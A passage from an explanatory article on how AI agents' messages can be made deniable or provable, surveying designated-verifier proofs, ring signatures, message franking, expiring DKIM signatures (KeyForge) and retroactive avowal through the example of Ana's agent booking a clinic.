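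She would also depend on the clinic to keep its records editable, use hardware that does not certify messages, and publish no receipts for them. Collins and colleagues point out that a sender can choose to encrypt a message but cannot fully control whether it is deniable, because that depends on what the recipient can forge. The clinic could promise to meet these conditions, but a dishonest employee could still make a certified copy.

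For this reason, Collins and colleagues suggest that people who want strong deniability may need anonymity instead. If Ana's agent asked its question with an anonymous credential and gave no personal details, the clinic's hardware could certify only that some authorised agent had asked. Her own operator could still link the question to her, so she would need to control the operator's log either way.

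## Designs that make a message provable to some people or for a limited time

Anonymity protects Ana only until she books in her own name. She might want messages that carry her name to be provable to an arbitrator but not to a thief, or provable for only a week. Cryptographers have built tools for both, but all of them share one limit.

As in the simulation test, suppose the judge is a program, D, that outputs 1 when it accepts that Ana's agent wrote a message. Convincing evidence requires Pr[D(real message) = 1] to be close to 1, and Pr[D(forged message) = 1] to be close to 0 for every forger who lacks the agent's key. Deniability requires at least one such forger to be able to make the two probabilities nearly equal. These requirements contradict each other, so the same evidence cannot be both convincing and deniable to the same judge at the same time.

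A designer can make a message provable to a moderator but deniable to the public by giving the moderator a key that the public lacks. A designer can also make messages provable for a limited time, for example by releasing information a week later that makes them easy to forge. An agent can also sign some messages, such as payments, and leave others, such as questions, deniable. These designs limit only cryptographic evidence, so a witness or a server's log may still convince a judge that the agent sent a message.

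### Proofs that convince only the recipient

In *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (1996), Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo wanted to let a sender choose who a proof could convince. In one example, a voting centre proves to a voter that it counted his vote. The voter should be able to check the proof, but an armed criminal who forces him to hand it over should learn nothing from it about how he voted.

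In their solution, Ana's agent proves a weaker statement to the clinic: "I signed this question, or I know the clinic's secret key." The clinic knows that nobody else has its key, so it concludes that Ana's agent signed the question. A judge who sees the same proof can't draw that conclusion, because the clinic could have made the proof with its own key.

The proof relies on a trapdoor commitment. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it, so that the person who made it can open it later but cannot change it. A trapdoor is a secret that does allow the change. Jakobsson and colleagues give this example of a formula for a commitment c to a number w:

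c = gʷ × yʳ mod p

Here g and p are public numbers, y is the clinic's public key and r is a random number. Suppose g is 2, p is 23 and the clinic's secret key is 3, so its public key is 2³ = 8. Ana's agent commits to 4 and picks 5 as its random number. The commitment is 2⁴ × 8⁵ = 2¹⁹, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. The clinic knows that 8 is 2³, so it can work out that 2⁷ × 8⁴ is also 2¹⁹ and open the same commitment as 7. With numbers of realistic size, Ana's agent has no practical way to do this.

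The clinic can use this ability to fake a proof. The prover in such a proof has to answer an unpredictable challenge, and anyone who knew the challenge in advance could prepare an answer without the signing key. The challenge is the sum of a hash and the committed number. Ana's agent has to fix its number before it can compute the hash, so it can't predict the sum. The clinic can choose a challenge, prepare an answer to it, compute the hash, and then open the commitment as the number that makes the sum equal the chosen challenge.

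The design depends on the clinic knowing its own secret key. Jakobsson and colleagues describe how a recipient could cheat by generating the key with an accomplice, so that each holds only part of it. If the clinic did this with a data broker, the broker would know that the clinic could not have faked the proof alone, and would therefore believe it. Ana's agent can require the clinic to prove in advance that somebody knows the key, but the clinic and the broker could still produce that proof together. The hardware attack in *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation* exploits the same weakness, because a protected program holds the key, so the clinic cannot use it to forge anything.

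A ring signature with two members has much the same effect. In Rivest, Shamir and Tauman's *How to Leak a Secret*, two companies exchange drafts of a contract. Each wants to know that a draft is authentic, but neither wants the other to be able to prove years later what it proposed. A ring signature from the pair meets both needs. A MAC would too, but the companies would have to agree on a shared key first. With a ring signature, the sender needs only the recipient's public key, so Ana's agent could authenticate its first message to a clinic. In Rivest and colleagues' version, signing takes about as much computation as an ordinary signature plus one or two multiplications for the other member. Katsumata and colleagues describe a proposed quantum-resistant replacement for Signal's handshake that also gets its deniability from ring signatures.

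Ana could also restrict who can rely on someone else's signature. Laguillaumie, Libert and Quisquater (2006) describe schemes, first proposed in 2003, in which anyone who holds a signature can convert it into one that only a chosen person can verify. If the clinic signed Ana's receipt with such a scheme, she could send her insurer a converted copy. The insurer would know the receipt was genuine, but a thief who stole the insurer's files could not prove that to a buyer.

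### Message franking

If the clinic's agent lies to Ana, a proof that convinces only her doesn't help, because she can't use it to show anyone else what the agent said. Message franking lets the recipient of an encrypted message prove its contents to a moderator. Facebook introduced it so that people could report abuse in Secret Conversations, its encrypted chats. *SoK* (2022), a survey of moderation in encrypted systems, describes Facebook's version, which uses an HMAC, a type of MAC, as a commitment to the message.

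Suppose that the two agents use a messaging platform and the clinic's agent tells Ana's that the deposit is refundable. In outline, franking would work like this:

1. **The sender commits to the message.** The clinic's agent picks a random key and uses it to compute an HMAC of the message. It encrypts the message and the random key for Ana's agent, and sends them with the HMAC.
2. **The platform adds a tag.** The platform can't read the message, but it knows which account sent it. It uses a secret key of its own to compute a MAC over the commitment, the names of the sender and recipient, and the time. It forwards this tag with the message.
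3. **The recipient checks the commitment.** Ana's agent decrypts the message and recomputes the HMAC. If the result doesn't match, it rejects the message, because it would not be able to report it later.
4. **The recipient reports the message.** If the clinic refuses a refund, Ana sends the platform the message, the random key, the commitment and the tag.
5. **The platform verifies the report.** It recomputes the HMAC and the tag. If both match, the clinic's account sent exactly these words.

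The clinic can't claim it sent different words, because it has no practical way to find a second message that fits the commitment. Ana can't invent a promise, because she lacks the platform's key. The platform doesn't need to store the messages. According to *Outside Looking In* (2022), a report on moderation in encrypted systems, franking can also protect people who report illegal images by letting them show they received the image and did not create it.

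*SoK* (2023), a later survey with the same short title, notes that franking ends deniability towards the moderator but preserves it towards anyone who lacks the moderator's key. A thief who steals Ana's messages and their tags therefore can't prove to a buyer that the messages are genuine. But if Ana takes the clinic to court, the judge can't verify the tag either and has to rely on the platform's word. The platform could lie, and its key would let it make a valid tag for a message the clinic never sent.

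A single message can also be useless without its context. If Ana's agent asks whether the deposit is refundable and the clinic's agent answers "Yes", a report of that one word doesn't show what the clinic's agent was answering. Namavari and Ristenpart (2025), in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, note that real reporting systems ask users to disclose several messages, while earlier research covered only one at a time. Their protocols let a user report part of a conversation and let the moderator verify the messages' contents and order. Ana could then report the question about refunds and its answer without revealing her questions about treatment.

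### A moderator outside the platform

Ordinary franking requires a platform that knows who sent each message. Agents from different companies often contact each other directly, so there may be no such platform. *Asymmetric Message Franking* (Tyagi, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) presents a version for messaging systems that hide the sender from the platform. The moderator can also be a separate organisation, which would suit agents better.

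The clinic's agent signs the message with a designated-verifier signature that only the moderator can check. Including the clinic's name in the commitment isn't enough, because an impostor could write it there too. Without further proof, Ana's agent couldn't tell whether the signature was valid, and a dishonest clinic could send promises that she could never report. The clinic's agent therefore adds a second proof, designated for Ana's agent, that the moderator will accept the signature.

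Tyagi and colleagues worked out which forgeries the system should allow. Anyone should be able to make a fake that fools the public, so that a leaked message proves nothing. Anyone with the moderator's key should be able to make fakes that pass the moderator's own test, so that old messages don't become provable if somebody steals and publishes the key. But Ana must not be able to use her own key to make a fake that fools the moderator, because she could then frame the clinic.

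Their signatures were under 500 bytes and took under 10 milliseconds to process. In a demonstration, users exchanged private messages on Twitter and reported them to an outside service that scored the messages for abuse. Issa, Alhaddad and Varia later built a faster version, *Hecate*. *Mild Asymmetric Message Franking* (2024) limits moderation to illegal messages, to address the concern that a moderator could examine any message.

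For Ana's booking, the moderator could be a consumer arbitration office. The clinic's agent would frank its answers to that office, and Ana's agent would leave her questions deniable. If the clinic broke a promise, Ana could prove to the office that the clinic's agent had made it. This would largely answer the objection that deniable channels protect liars, at least in disputes that both sides are willing to take to arbitration.

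Ana and the clinic would first have to agree on a moderator. The clinic might prefer its own trade association, and Ana might reasonably refuse. The office could also forge messages with its key, so a court reviewing its decision would have to trust that it hadn't. Reporting an answer could also reveal the question. "Yes, we treat addiction to painkillers" leaves little doubt about what Ana's agent asked, even if nobody can prove it.

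### How DKIM made leaked email provable

Some evidence is useful only briefly. For example, mail servers sign outgoing email using a system called DKIM so that the receiving server can recognise spam and forgeries when a message arrives. Although nobody intended it, the signature stays valid long after that.

In 2016, WikiLeaks published stolen emails from the Democratic National Committee and other people in US politics. Specter, Park and Green (2019) recount in *KeyForge* that outsiders verified some of these emails using DKIM signatures from Google's mail server, and that the results sometimes contradicted party officials who had disowned the messages. WikiLeaks has a page about checking these signatures. A DKIM signature authenticates only the sending domain, but that is usually enough to make a leak credible, because outsiders cannot easily send mail through someone else's Gmail account.

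Recipients could delete the signatures after checking them, but this would not protect a sender from a dishonest recipient. A mail server could change its keys every few minutes and publish the old private keys, so that anyone could forge old messages. Specter and colleagues consider this impractical because administrators usually change keys by hand, and other servers keep copies of public keys and might check new mail against an old one.

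### Signatures that expire

With KeyForge, a server keeps the same public key for up to two years but uses a different secret key for every 15 minutes:

1. **The server derives its keys from one master secret.** The master secret gives a key for each year, the year's key gives a key for each month, and so on down to the day and the quarter-hour.
2. **It signs each email with a key that will soon expire.** The key belongs to the quarter-hour that contains the time 15 minutes from now, which leaves time for delivery.
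3. **The receiving server checks the signature before the key expires.** It can do this with the sender's long-lived public key.
4. **The sending server publishes the expired secret key.** Anyone can then forge an email from that domain with a valid signature for that quarter-hour.

When a month ends, the server can publish that month's key instead of nearly 3,000 separate keys, because anyone can derive those keys from it. With four levels of keys over two years, the published data averages about 2 kilobytes, compared with about 1.7 megabytes for a single level.

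Specter and colleagues tested KeyForge on a laptop, where signing an email took about 1.4 milliseconds and checking one took about 32 milliseconds. At those speeds, the laptop could sign 62 million emails a day or check 2.7 million. Each KeyForge signature used 42 per cent less bandwidth than a common type of DKIM signature.

To choose the delay, they looked at leaked emails from John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. Of 48,246 emails with readable delivery times, 47,349, or 98 per cent, arrived within 15 minutes. With a 15-minute delay, the other 897 could have arrived too late for the receiving server to trust their signatures. A longer delay would let servers trust more of these late emails, but it would also let someone who broke into an account prove that more of its recent mail was genuine.

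An intruder who watches an account can still publish each email as it arrives, before its signature expires. KeyForge therefore includes "forge-on-request", which lets the clinic ask Ana's mail server for a signed email in her name with any text it likes. The server sends that email only to the clinic, and the clinic can't use it to deceive anyone else's mail server. But because the clinic can get such emails, even a fresh signature proves little to an outsider.

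Forge-on-request would be particularly important for agents that keep tamper-evident logs. Suppose the clinic's agent gives an outsider the hash of its latest log entries every five minutes. The hash would show that the clinic had Ana's signed message before the key expired, when an outsider could not yet have forged it. A log kept for ordinary security reasons would therefore make the message permanently provable, unless the clinic could have requested a forgery. With forge-on-request, the log shows only that the clinic had a signed message, which might be a forgery it requested.

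TimeForge, a second design by Specter and colleagues, doesn't require the server to publish keys. The sender proves that they have either a valid signature on the message or an official timestamp from at least 15 minutes after it. Nobody can have such a timestamp when the message arrives, but later anyone can get one and make the same proof. This protects Ana even if her mail provider forgets to release its keys. However, to forge a message immediately, a recipient needs more help from their mail server than in KeyForge.

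### The mail server's own records

Collins and colleagues object that a forged signature may not be enough. Ana's mail server could log a genuine email differently from a forgery that the clinic requested, or store the two in separate databases. A court could then demand these records and find out which message was real.

Specter and colleagues acknowledge that a trusted server with full logs could settle who wrote an email, but they exclude this possibility from their model by assuming that nobody accepts a party's word merely because of its reputation. That assumption is reasonable for anonymous thieves, whose customers can't ask Google to check its records, but much less realistic in court. KeyForge would therefore protect Ana well against the sale of stolen messages, but a judge could still obtain her provider's logs.

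An agent operator could limit how long its Web Bot Auth signatures serve as proof by publishing its old private keys. It would have to wait longer than 15 minutes before publishing a key, because sites may rely on a stored copy of the operator's public keys for a day. It would also have to make sure all genuine signatures made with that key had expired.

If the signature on every request expired quickly, people would lose evidence they need. The dispute over Ana's deposit began weeks after she paid, by which time the signature would no longer have proved anything. KeyForge lets senders set different delays for different messages, and Specter and colleagues suggest that signatures on emails in an important contract negotiation might expire slowly or never. Ana's agent could let the signature on its enquiry expire after a day and keep the payment provable for as long as she might need to dispute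 it.

### Deciding later to prove a conversation

People sometimes want to prove that they had a conversation they meant to keep deniable. *NOTRY* (Wang, Cohney and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who are falsely accused and whose deniable chat would give them an alibi. Its protocol lets the two people "avow" the chat afterwards, proving that it is genuine.

The method uses two public numbers, g and h, chosen so that nobody knows how to write one as a power of the other. Ana's agent picks a secret number a and sends hᵃ. The clinic's agent picks b and sends hᵇ. Multiplying these gives a shared value X:

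X = hᵃ × hᵇ = hᵃ⁺ᵇ

Both agents also prove their identities, but someone without their keys could fake these proofs by constructing X as a power of g instead. An outsider can't tell which method produced X, so the conversation is deniable. To avow it, the two agents prove together that they know a + b. This rules out a fake, because anyone who could write X as a power of both g and h could also work out how g and h are related. Each agent knows only its own part of the sum, so neither can avow the conversation alone.

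In the protocol Wang and colleagues tested, the two parties can prove to everyone that a conversation was theirs, or prove it only to a particular judge, who then can't pass the proof on. In their tests, it needed about eight times as much communication and computation as Signal, but setting up a key still took only about a millisecond.

Avowal would help Ana if she and the clinic both wanted to prove what was said, for example to show her insurer that she asked about a knee operation before her policy changed. It would not help with the deposit dispute, because the clinic could refuse to cooperate or delete its secret. Franking suits that dispute better because the recipient can report a message without the sender's consent, although only to a moderator chosen in advance.

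The insurer would also need to know that the conversation was not made up later, because Ana and the clinic could fabricate a new chat and avow that instead. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the judge has an authentic log of the original encrypted messages, but they leave the log's design to others. Whoever kept the log would know that Ana's agent and the clinic had been in contact, unless the log hid that too.

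The ability to avow a conversation also exposes users to pressure to do so. Suppose Ana's employer demands proof of what she discussed with the clinic. If her agent had used an ordinary deniable protocol, she could truthfully answer that no such proof is possible. Because avowal makes proof possible, a refusal may look like an admission. Her agent could delete its secret after a month, but she could then no longer use the conversation in her own defence.

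Other designs let one person decide whether a message can be proved. Ebrahimi's *Non-Binding (Designated Verifier) Signature* proposes a signature that the signer can either disown or later prove to a judge. That would be convenient for Ana, but the clinic would have little reason to accept it for a payment. *Designated Confirmer Signatures Revisited* (2007) describes a signature that only a named third party can check directly. The third party can also convert it into an ordinary signature. An arbitrator in that role would resemble an escrow agent, but would release proof of a message instead of a name.

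### A deniable question, a signed payment and a private receipt

Ana's agent can use existing tools to make its payments provable but not its questions. It could ask about the treatment with a two-member ring signature and pay the deposit with an ordinary signed mandate. The clinic could then issue one of Figuera's encrypted receipts, whose contents only Ana and the clinic would know. The clinic would have proof of the payment, and Ana would have proof of what the clinic acknowledged receiving, but neither could prove what her agent had asked.

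The payment can reveal what the enquiry was about. If the clinic treats only addiction, a payment to it discloses almost as much as the enquiry did. At a general clinic, the amount could identify the treatment if the deposit is 200 euros for addiction therapy and 150 for everything else. The general clinic could prevent this by charging the same deposit for all treatments.

A reference from one part to the other is more dangerous. Suppose the signed payment includes a hash of the whole conversation, so that a judge can later tell which terms Ana's agent accepted. The clinic could then publish the conversation, and anyone could check its hash against the one in the payment. Ana's agent would in effect have signed every question it asked, and the ring signature would no longer protect her. An audit system that links each action to the messages that led to it could cause this by accident.

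The payment should therefore refer only to a separate offer that contains the price, the date and the refund terms. Ana may also want the offer to name the treatment, in case the clinic provides the wrong one. The offer could include a hash of the treatment's name combined with a long random number, and Ana would reveal the name and number only to an arbitrator. But the clinic also knows them and could reveal them to others. Once Ana has signed for a treatment, she can no longer plausibly deny that she booked it. Deniability still protects the other treatments that her agent asked about and the reasons it gave.

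Receipts can also link the enquiry to the payment, because each one shows a hash of the agent's token. If the clinic issues receipts for both under the same token, someone who learns from the payment that the token is Ana's also learns that her agent contacted the clinic earlier. Her agent should use a different token for each and ask for no receipt for the enquiry.

Ana's anonymous enquiry is harder to link to her if her agent waits before booking in her name. Suppose the clinic receives 40 anonymous enquiries in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes on average. If the agent books three minutes after its enquiry, the clinic can probably guess which one was hers. If it waits until the next day, any of the 40 could have been hers, though the clinic can narrow them down if only some were about the treatment she booked.

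### Which parties each design relies on

Figuera designed the receipts for AI agents, while the other designs in this section came from research on email, chat and signatures between people. Figuera's survey of similar projects from 2024 to 2026 describes several that use ordinary signatures. In Agent Receipts, the agent's platform signs. In Pipelock and AgentROA, software the operator controls signs. Signet lets the service that receives a request sign its response, and can encrypt the receipts. Encrypting a signed receipt does not make it deniable. A designated-verifier signature would, but it would also make the receipt less useful to Ana in a dispute.

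| Design | Who can verify a message | Until when | Who could frame the sender | Who must be trustworthy | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated-verifier or two-member ring signature | The recipient | No fixed limit | The recipient, if others take its word | The recipient, to control its own key | Proposed for messages between people and companies |
| Message franking | The recipient and the platform | While the platform keeps its key | The platform | The platform | Facebook's encrypted chats between people |
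| Asymmetric franking | The recipient and a chosen moderator | While the moderator keeps its key | The moderator | The moderator | Prototype for private messages on Twitter |
| KeyForge | The receiving mail server | About 15 minutes | The recipient at once, and anyone after the delay | The mail server, to publish old keys and keep no revealing logs | Prototype for email |
| Retroactive avowal | The recipient, and later a judge if both parties agree | Until either party deletes its secret | Anyone, but only with a chat that nobody has avowed | Whoever keeps the log of encrypted messages | Prototype for chat |
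| Deniable question, signed payment and encrypted receipt | The clinic for the question, anyone for the payment, and Ana for the receipt | No fixed limit | The clinic, but only for the question | The clinic and Ana's operator, to keep the parts separate | Receipts designed for AI agents, which no service had adopted by May 2026 |
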